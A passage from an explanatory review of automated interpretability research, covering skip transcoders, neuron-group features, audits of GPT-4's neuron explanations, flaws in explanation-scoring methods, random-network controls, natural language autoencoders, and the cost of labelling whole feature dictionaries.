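The matrix W_skip carries the part of the layer's behaviour that is proportional to the input, and the sparse features account for the rest. The team trained autoencoders and skip transcoders of equal size on the same layers and text, and used Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and judge for both. Each detection score below covers about 500 features, and each simulation score 50.

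| Subject model | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder | Simulation, autoencoder | Simulation, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The skip transcoder scored higher in every case, and its explanations also worked better for weak activations. This is one of the best-controlled comparisons available, because only the architecture and the training target differ. The detection gain was smallest in Gemma, the largest of the four models, but four models from three families are too few to establish a trend. The simulation scores cover only passages that activate the feature, so they can't be compared with the 2023 score of 0.15.

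### Features built from groups of neurons

Autoencoders and transcoders learn their directions from scratch, so a feature needn't correspond to any mechanism in the model. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) instead build each feature from a small set of neurons that tend to fire together.

They record the neurons' activations over many tokens in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

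A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. Each entry of Y is the amount one feature contributes on one token. These amounts can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. Y also shows directly which text produced a feature, and GPT-4o-mini uses that text to describe the feature.

To test a description, GPT-4o-mini wrote five sentences that fitted it and five neutral ones. The score is the natural logarithm of the feature's average similarity to the model's activations on the fitting sentences divided by its average similarity on the neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, over three quarters of the features scored above zero, meaning that they were more similar to the activations on the fitting sentences. The features did about as well as those of large public autoencoders, and better than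 those of autoencoders the team trained on the same data with the same number of features.

Only the team's own autoencoders allow a direct comparison, because the public ones have far larger dictionaries and their descriptions came from Neuronpedia rather than from the team's prompts. The neuron groups also did better when the researchers used features to steer the model's output, which suggests that the groups capture something the model uses. But the method found only 100 to 400 features per layer, and it may pick out the most common concepts, which could be the easiest to describe.

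The groups may also explain why single neurons are confusing. Features for the different days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day adds some of its own. A neuron in the core would respond to any day of the week, so the label "Monday" would be too narrow for it, though that label might fit a neuron outside the core.

### Models built to be readable

Developers could also make a model's own neurons readable from the start. One approach is to train with most weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few inputs. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote is an extreme example. Another approach is to limit how many neurons can be active at once.

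Bricken and colleagues had tried sparse activations before turning to autoencoders, and concluded that the approach couldn't fully work. Their example has a single on/off neuron and four equally common concepts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Responding to two unrelated concepts gives the lower loss, so training favours it even without superposition. An autoencoder avoids this problem because it minimises squared error rather than prediction loss.

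A result from October 2026 is more encouraging. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model with a TopK limit on its neurons' activations and reports AutoInterp scores for 100 of them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines this score as the share of test passages on which a judge, given the explanation, correctly predicts whether the unit fires. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

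The two results may be compatible. The argument from Bricken and colleagues applies when concepts outnumber neurons, and in their example four neurons would remove any reason to combine A with B. The sparse model's first layer has at least 7,792 neurons, more than a layer of GPT-2 XL has, and the stories it was tested on may involve fewer concepts than general text. The scores are also consistent with some neurons having mixed meanings. It is not yet known whether the approach works for a model the size of GPT-4, and it can't make existing models easier to read.

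### Were neurons that bad after all?

By 2026, some researchers thought the field had abandoned neurons too quickly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that recent work on circuits had stopped using neurons as a baseline, and argues that evaluations of any new dictionary method should include one.

Shabalin, who had co-written the 2025 paper in favour of transcoders, and Piotrowski made that comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and kept only the strongest activations in a layer. They checked how well a judge could tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features on each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the whole range of activations.

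They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. Early layers had far fewer neuron features than late layers, where they made up between 6% (in the 1B model) and 37% (in the 27B model) of the dictionary in the Gemma 3 models. Because these late-layer neuron features fire so often, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

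A typical neuron feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same text. This suggests that many transcoder features get better scores because the transcoder kept the neuron's clearest activations and removed the weaker ones that made it hard to describe, leaving fewer activations to explain.

Neuron features are also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point and looked for features that appeared in both. With dictionaries of 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. They conclude that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders find, but their figures make this less certain for larger dictionaries. With a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, and fewer than half of those were neuron features.

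Features still have a clear advantage for narrow concepts. The researchers took 1,500 common two-word phrases, found the unit that best detected each one, and checked whether that unit's strongest activation was on the phrase. This was true for 76% of the phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. A neuron catalogue would therefore miss much fine detail, even if every label in it were accurate for strong activations.

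GPT-2 XL's neurons may also have been unusually hard to explain. Newer models such as Llama use gated neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that this design may let a layer hold more concepts while keeping its activations sparse. If so, some of the improvement since 2023 came from changes that developers made for other reasons, not from better explainers or sparse autoencoders.

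## Does a high score show that an explanation is true?

A high score shows only that an explanation fits the texts used to test it. These are usually a mix of texts that make the neuron or feature very active and unrelated texts that leave it inactive. An explanation can score well on them and still be too broad, too narrow, or wrong about text from another source. It can also accurately describe something the model never learned.

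### An audit of GPT-4's best explanations

Huang and colleagues published their audit in September 2023, four months after OpenAI's paper. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on every input the explanation describes and on nothing else.

To find inputs that fit the explanation but don't make the neuron fire, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. To find inputs that make the neuron fire but don't fit the explanation, they searched a large body of text for passages on which it fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

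On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs its explanation described, and the explanation described 50% of the inputs on which the neuron fired. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56 out of 1 for GPT-4's explanations and 0 when the researchers paired the same explanations with random neurons.

Many of the errors involve a neuron that responds to only part of a category. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". Another neuron was explained as responding to four-digit years, but it fired on 1959 and not on 2003.

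OpenAI's method can miss such errors, as the "don't stop" example showed. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is given the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". If one random excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the explanation gets a perfect score in 99.5% of tests, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. If a neuron had a clear main trigger and some weak activity elsewhere, its explanation would seem very incomplete. The 64% figure doesn't have this problem, because a low threshold for firing can only raise it.

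The sample covered only explanations that OpenAI had scored 0.8 or higher. Within it, explanations with higher scores were no more accurate (the correlation with F1 was −0.1), so a developer who picked the highest-scoring entries in OpenAI's catalogue would not have got more reliable ones. The sample doesn't show whether an explanation that scores 0.8 is more accurate than one that scores 0.2.

Some explanations are too vague to be true or false. More than 30% of those in the catalogue contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's explanation is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it isn't clear whether the neuron should fire on mozzarella or on lasagne. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead. Anyone could then run an explanation as a test, as they could with the Python translations of the Breakout network. But it is hard to see how to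 write "phrases related to community" as a program without using another language model.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their explanations suggest. To test whether a neuron represents the year, for example, they run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but substitute the recorded activation. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

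They designed tasks like this for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. Swapping one neuron rarely changes an answer, so they swapped whole groups. They ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, swapped the top 1%, then larger shares up to 100%, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. For comparison, they also swapped neurons chosen at random and neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test inputs.

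Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than neurons chosen using their activations. Someone who used the catalogue to choose which neurons to edit would usually do no better than chance.

OpenAI never claimed that its explanations described effects, so failing this test doesn't make them false. The comparison with the neurons chosen by activation is more damaging, because it also relied only on what triggers each neuron. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Accurate descriptions of triggers would presumably have pointed to many of the same neurons. (That selection had an advantage, though, because it used activations from the test inputs themselves.)

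Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron reliably changed the answer. They also trained a weighted sum of several neurons with similar explanations to predict a concept. With 16 such neurons, the F1 score rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so the explanations added very little.

### The same neuron in different text

Researchers knew before 2023 that a neuron's top examples could mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* had described a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, that seemed to respond to song titles, but only in one dataset. In BookCorpus, a collection of books, the neuron's top sentences suggested yet another meaning. The paper presents this as a general and reproducible effect in BERT and recommends testing on several datasets.

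*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. The likely cause it describes is that BERT's internal vectors for sentences cluster by dataset, so clearly that a simple classifier can tell which dataset a sentence came from. The top examples from one dataset therefore come from one region of the model's activations, and a pattern that holds there may not hold elsewhere.

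One reply is to use varied text from the start. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that strongly promote a specific next token, using examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. Every neuron's top examples came from at least two of those datasets. The paper argues that a pattern in such varied text is more meaningful, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came only from one kind of text, such as ordinary prose.

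OpenAI took its excerpts from GPT-2's training text, so the scores are a reasonable guide to how a neuron behaves on similar text, but a much weaker guide to how it behaves on unusual inputs.

### Measures that miss broad explanations

The audit's result follows partly from how researchers score a comparison. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks 18 measures by spoiling correct explanations. In the "missing labels" check, the explanation loses a random half of the inputs it should cover. In the "extra labels" check, it gains random inputs until it covers twice as many as it should. A sound measure should give the spoiled explanation a lower score in both checks.

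On many measures, a high score doesn't show that an explanation is true. Suppose, for example, that a neuron fires on 1,000 passages out of a million. The table compares four measures for this case. Coverage is the share of the 1,000 passages that the explanation fits. Balanced accuracy is the average of coverage and the share of the other passages that the explanation excludes.

| Explanation | Coverage | Balanced accuracy | Correlation | F1 |
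|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad (fits 1,000 extra passages) | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Too narrow (fits only 500 of the 1,000) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The broad explanation is wrong about half of the passages it fits, but its balanced accuracy hardly changes because those 1,000 errors are a tiny fraction of the 999,000 passages where the neuron is silent. This problem gets worse the more rarely a neuron is active, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce features that are rarely active.

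Researchers measure coverage when they show people a neuron's top examples and ask whether the explanation fits. An explanation can't lose marks on this measure for being too broad, which helps to explain the high ratings in the prompt study by Lee and colleagues.

Checks on real neurons in image and language models gave results similar to the arithmetic. The table gives the share of neurons for which each measure fell noticeably when the explanation became too broad. AUC is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one.

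| Measure | Neurons for which the score fell |
|---|---|
| Correlation on ordinary samples | 99.9% |
| F1 | 99.8% |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 60% |
| AUC | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% |
| Coverage | 0% |

OpenAI's formula was therefore sound, but applying it to top-and-random samples made it behave more like coverage. The paper found the same weakness in tests on neurons whose meaning is already known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation scored 0.88 at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones, and top-and-random correlation scored 0.66.

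The obvious remedy is to test explanations on harder negative examples, which are texts that fit the explanation, or nearly fit it, but may leave the neuron inactive. Huang and colleagues used such texts, and OpenAI did something similar in its revision step when it tested the "not all" neuron on new sentences containing "all". Trying to prove an explanation wrong in this way is a better test than collecting more examples that support it.

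*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out, however, that tests built only from generated text favour explanations that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on all cats and the explanation is "black cats", every sentence written to fit the explanation will activate the neuron. Only a search of ordinary text would show that the neuron also fires on other cats.

### Features that miss matching texts

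The remaining doubts also apply to sparse autoencoder features. One is that a feature may respond to only an arbitrary subset of the texts it seems to be about. Tian, Tian and Hu measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) without using explanations, so that a bad description wouldn't count against a good feature.

For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. A feature for watermelons, for instance, should fire on new passages about watermelons.

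In a test of a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. The raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the real ones, compared with 83% when the passage was itself a real example. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

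The true rate of insensitive features is uncertain because the team had to exclude most of the features it sampled. A feature needed at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and it had to keep firing when the team shortened those passages. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 remained. The team thinks this filtering may favour simple features, which would make the 6% estimate too low for the whole dictionary.

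Larger dictionaries had less sensitive features on average. One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity can make the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. The mathematics feature then fails to activate on some text about mathematics, even though its label fits all the text that does activate it.

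A high score can mislead someone who takes a feature's inactivity to mean that a text doesn't match the feature's explanation. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. The texts that activate it may all be harmful requests, and its explanation may score 0.9, even though the feature fails to activate on many other harmful requests.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

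Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what happens when a model has learned nothing that could be explained. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each matrix of trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, sometimes keeping the model's learned vectors for individual tokens.

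Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder and judged the explanations with EleutherAI's fuzzing method. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features of the random networks scored about as well as features of the trained ones. In a further control, each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, and the features scored close to chance.

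The control points to the reason. A random network turns the word "papers" into a strange vector, but into a similar one each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Suppose that the input is x = Dz, where z records which few items are present and the columns of D are their directions. If the network multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

This is still a sum of the same few items, but with directions WD instead of D. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions between such steps, and small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may even make their inputs sparser. They don't settle which effect explains their result.

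Most features of the random networks respond to one or a few particular tokens. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one feature fired on "papers", and its explanation correctly described this. The score was therefore accurate, but the explanation didn't describe anything the model had learned.

Some explanations were wrong even when the feature was simple. One feature in a random copy fired on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its explanation described nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

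The trained and random networks did differ on another measure, which Heap and colleagues used to calculate how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. This measure, entropy, is zero if a single token accounts for all of the activation. It rose in later layers of the trained networks but mostly stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

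Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random versions of their smallest models. If the gap keeps shrinking as models grow, average scores will be least informative about the models that OpenAI most wanted to interpret. But the evidence for this trend comes from one family of models, and the largest of them is small by current standards.

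Researchers should also score a randomised copy of the model, because a feature that can be found in an untrained network isn't evidence that they have discovered how the trained one works.

### Scoring without reading the explanation

In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examines the test data instead of the explanations. In fuzzing tests, a judge decides whether marked tokens fit the explanation, but the way researchers crop and mark the passages often gives away the answer.

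Neuronpedia stores thousands of past tests for features of GPT-2 Small. It cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the token with that activation is nearly always the ninth. In passages that don't activate the feature, more tokens are marked, and the marks are in other positions. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore requires neither the explanation nor the words in the passage.

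The table compares several such rules with the language models that originally did the scoring. Fuzzing scores are balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, and simulation scores are correlations.

| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 features of GPT-2 Small, fuzzing | Is the middle token marked? | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 500 features of GPT-2 Small, fuzzing | How many tokens are marked? | 0.97 | 0.84 |
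| 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing | How many tokens are marked? | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, simulation | Is this one of the first five passages? | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The last row concerns OpenAI's 2023 data, which lists each neuron's five top passages before the five random ones. Predicting activity on every token of the first five passages, and none on the rest, scores higher than GPT-4's simulation of the neuron. GPT-4 wasn't given the passages in that order, so it couldn't have used this method. The result shows how much of the score depends on recognising which passages are active rather than which tokens. A predictor given only each passage's average activation would score 0.29.

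EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw. It always marks negative examples at the same position, and a rule based on that position scores 0.98 on examples Chen built with the code. The software also reuses some passages, so for every feature, the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test passages.

These figures warrant caution. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If the marks in the negative examples were placed at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.88, which is no longer clearly better than the language models. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on this guess. Chen devised the rule for OpenAI's data after looking at the data, which makes it easier to find a rule that works.

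The position of the marks could have let the language models answer without using the explanations, but that doesn't show that they did. The models rarely followed the marks when their position pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per model. The judge in the study by Paulo and colleagues also scored near chance when given random explanations, whereas a judge relying mainly on the marks would have scored higher.

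Chen ran a similar check without the position cue, using 64-token passages in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model built to choose among fixed answers, simulated 49 features with a correlation of 0.33. When it received the explanation of a different feature, the correlation fell to 0.01. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 0.19 to 0.02, so both models were clearly using the explanations.

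Jev had scored 0.48 for the same features on Neuronpedia's passages. The passages also differed in length and in the mix of active and inactive ones, so the cue may not account for the whole drop. The features' ranking changed much less than their scores (rank correlation 0.73). Chen therefore concludes that the level of a published score is not very informative, but that there is no evidence so far that the rankings are wrong.

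Trained scorers are at greater risk of relying on cues other than the explanation. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.53 on new features. The same kind of model, trained without explanations, scored 0.44. On the passages without the position cue, the first model's score fell to 0.19.

Chen proposes that researchers report, beside every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. For fuzzing, they could also copy the pattern of marks from an activating passage onto each negative passage. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, any rule that reads only the marks averages a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. Chen proved this but didn't build or test such examples.

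### Leaving out the explanation

Another response is to measure whether a feature makes sense before anyone tries to describe it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ask a judge to pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate a feature. This intruder has about as many marked tokens as the others, which removes one of the cues Chen later found.

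The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the feature's strongest activations. For about one feature in seven, they were right less than 30% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do well on the same features as the researchers, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though its accuracy was usually slightly lower.

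This test avoids penalising a feature because its explanation is badly written, and it allows for features that people recognise but can't put into words. But it doesn't test any explanation. A feature that passes still needs a label before anyone can search for it or reason about it, and the label can be wrong. The feature for "papers" in an untrained network would presumably pass too.

Paulo and Belrose also mention a more demanding test they had tried earlier. If a language model can predict a feature's activations well, replacing the real activations with its predictions while the subject model runs should not reduce the subject model's performance much. They describe the results as mostly negative, which fits the low ablation scores OpenAI found for neurons.

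### Describing what a feature does

All of these scores concern what activates a neuron or feature. Some researchers instead start from its effect on the output, as EleutherAI did with intervention scoring. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) derive that effect directly from the weights, without text or an explainer model.

They start from the encoder weights wᵢ, which determine when feature i fires, and its direction dᵢ. The subject model has an input vector e for each token in its vocabulary and an output vector u, which it uses to compute how likely that token is to come next. Leaving out a rescaling step, Liu and Deng calculate two scores for every token:

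recognised = wᵢ · e

promoted = dᵢ · u

The tokens that one feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes most include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) had earlier used lists of promoted tokens to improve the descriptions that a language model writes. Liu and Deng read the lists themselves instead of having a language model write descriptions.

Researchers call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominate its effect. By this standard, about a quarter of features in the Gemma 2 models promote a coherent set of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features do this in the early layers, but over half do in the last layer. Features that recognise coherent tokens are common in the early layers and rare later. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose by inspection.

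These descriptions can be tested by ablation. Removing the freezer feature, for example, should make the model less likely to write "freezer". Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on a passage where it was active, and measured the change for that feature's top token. They compared this with the change from removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same place. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, usually by a wide margin. GPT-4's explanations of neurons never passed a comparable test, except partly for numbers.

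The method gives little information about the other three quarters of Gemma's features. Some of those may direct attention between tokens or prepare information for later layers, and a list of words can't describe those functions.

Ablation can also mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much damage removing each one did. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

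A few extremely large activations cause this by making the model's vectors vary mostly along a single direction. Each autoencoder rebuilds that direction from its own arbitrary set of features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features disturbs the cancellation and does a lot of damage, whatever the feature seems to be about. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

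This problem matters less for Liu and Deng's results, because they measured the effect on one predicted token rather than general damage. The Gemma 2 models also didn't show the problem, and Llama 3.1 8B had a milder form of it. But a researcher can't conclude that an explanation is right just because the feature is important.

### Which published scores to trust

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than the scores themselves. Paulo and colleagues, for example, used the same judge and procedure for features and neurons. Some of the gap they found between the two could still be an artefact, because features fire more sharply than neurons and sharp activations may leave stronger cues in the test data. Nobody seems to have checked this. The finding that a stronger explainer adds little is more reliable, since every explainer was given the same features.

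A single high score is good evidence that an explanation helps to pick out texts that strongly activate the neuron or feature, provided that a shuffled explanation scores near chance on the same data. That is enough for browsing a model's features and forming hypotheses about them. But the score doesn't establish that the feature will fire whenever its subject comes up, that the model learned the feature, or that changing it will have the effect its label suggests. Each of these claims needs a separate test, and the explanations in OpenAI's catalogue did badly on the tests that Huang and colleagues ran.

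OpenAI's prediction that better models would find better explanations is therefore hard to confirm from scores alone. A more capable explainer could earn a higher score by describing the top passages more fluently, without making fewer of the errors the audit found. Repeating the audit with explanations from a newer model would be a fairer test, but none of these studies did so.

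## How much of a large model have automatic explanations covered?

Researchers have published an explanation for every neuron in at least two language models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by 2026 standards. For much larger commercial models, companies have built dictionaries of millions of features but described only some of them. Labelling the rest looks affordable, but even a fully labelled dictionary would leave out much of what the model does. In a small test model, replacing one layer's activations with predictions based on written explanations damaged the model about as much as deleting the layer's output.

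### The catalogues so far

Both complete catalogues describe neurons, while work on commercial models has used features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model.

| Model | Year | Source | Units | Units explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Bills and colleagues, OpenAI | 307,200 neurons | All |
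| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2024 | Choi and colleagues, Transluce | 458,752 neurons | All |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | OpenAI | 16 million features | Number not stated |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic | 30 million features | Those needed for case studies |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2025 | Andrylie and colleagues | 2 million features | 540 |

The 540 features in the last row are about one in 3,900, and they aren't a random sample, because the researchers picked features that fire mainly on one language.

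The table leaves out Neuronpedia, which hosts explanations of features from public autoencoders for models such as GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoders that Andrylie and colleagues took from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, have 65,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Labelled features of small open models may therefore already outnumber the neurons in both complete catalogues.

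Even a catalogue that covers every neuron doesn't describe everything the neurons do. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover. The descriptions' average quality score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. In several layers, the scores form two clusters, one of well-described neurons and one of poorly described ones.

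### Frontier models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed to have explained every feature in these dictionaries, and it is unclear whether any developer has done so for a 2026 frontier model. It is also unclear whether anyone has tried using GPT-6 to explain its own neurons, as the LessWrong commenter predicted. The networks that GPT-6 Astra interpreted from their weights were tiny, and none was a copy of Astra.

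A method from Anthropic comes closer to having a model explain itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to turn its activations into words and back. The first copy receives the activation vector for a single token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second estimates the vector from this text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that makes the estimate accurate. The team, which includes Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing from the 2023 neuron paper, used the method on models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

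They measured success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

This score is 0 for a system that always guesses the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The copies first learned from summaries of the preceding text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method describes all of a layer's activity on a token at once, so it doesn't need a catalogue of neurons or features. The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does. In one test, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". When the researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse and converted the edit back into a change in the activations, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

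However, the explanations often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that such errors increased as reconstruction improved.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a reason: training rewards text that distinguishes one activation from another, and false details can do that as well as true ones. In its tests, the explanations supported the true account of an activation over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, they supported the true one only 56% to 64% of the time (chance is 50%). The explanations therefore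 convey an activation's general subject much more reliably than its details.

### What full coverage would cost

Transluce's catalogue cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Choi and colleagues spent $15,951 of that on writing descriptions and $5,174 on scoring them. Andrylie and colleagues paid about $50 for their 540 features, or 9.3 cents per feature, with $5 going to explanations and $45 to scoring.

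The table shows what larger sets of units would cost at these prices. The last two rows are there because OpenAI thinks fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or even trillions of features.

| Number of units | At 4.6 cents each | At 9.3 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million (GPT-4 dictionary) | $740,000 | $1.5 million |
| 30 million (Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary) | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |
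| 1 billion | $46 million | $93 million |
| 1 trillion | $46 billion | $93 billion |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what a company would pay. They leave out the cost of training the dictionary and of running a very large subject model to collect its activations. On the other hand, Transluce's price covers two descriptions per neuron, and a feature needs only one.

The cost also depends heavily on which model judges the explanations. Scoring accounts for $1.3 million of the $1.5 million in the first row. At the prices Paulo and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 70B, the same two kinds of score would cost about $200,000. A developer could avoid that cost too by skipping scoring, but would then not know which explanations to trust.

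Leike was therefore roughly right that a company could just use a lot of compute to run such a method on its biggest model, at least for dictionaries of the current size. If a full map needs a trillion features, the price per explanation would have to fall at least a thousandfold.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Labels for a sparse autoencoder's features describe only the activations that it manages to rebuild. Nothing describes the rest, the reconstruction error.

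To find out how much this error matters, researchers replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. When OpenAI did this with its 16 million features, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. It lost about as much performance as the last 90% of the training compute had added, and no label in the dictionary would account for that lost performance. This doesn't mean GPT-4 lost nine-tenths of its ability, because performance improves slowly as compute grows.

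Small models show similar losses. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) put a sparse autoencoder into one layer of Pythia 160M. The model then did about as well as an earlier version that had seen only 10% of the training data. With a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward layer, it did about as well as one that had seen 25%.

The errors compound when researchers replace many layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons in every feed-forward layer of an 18-layer test model with features. Using their largest dictionary for this model, which had 10 million features, the altered model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

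### Features that split

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary researchers train. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 300,000 to 30 million features. "Every feature" therefore only has a meaning relative to a particular dictionary.

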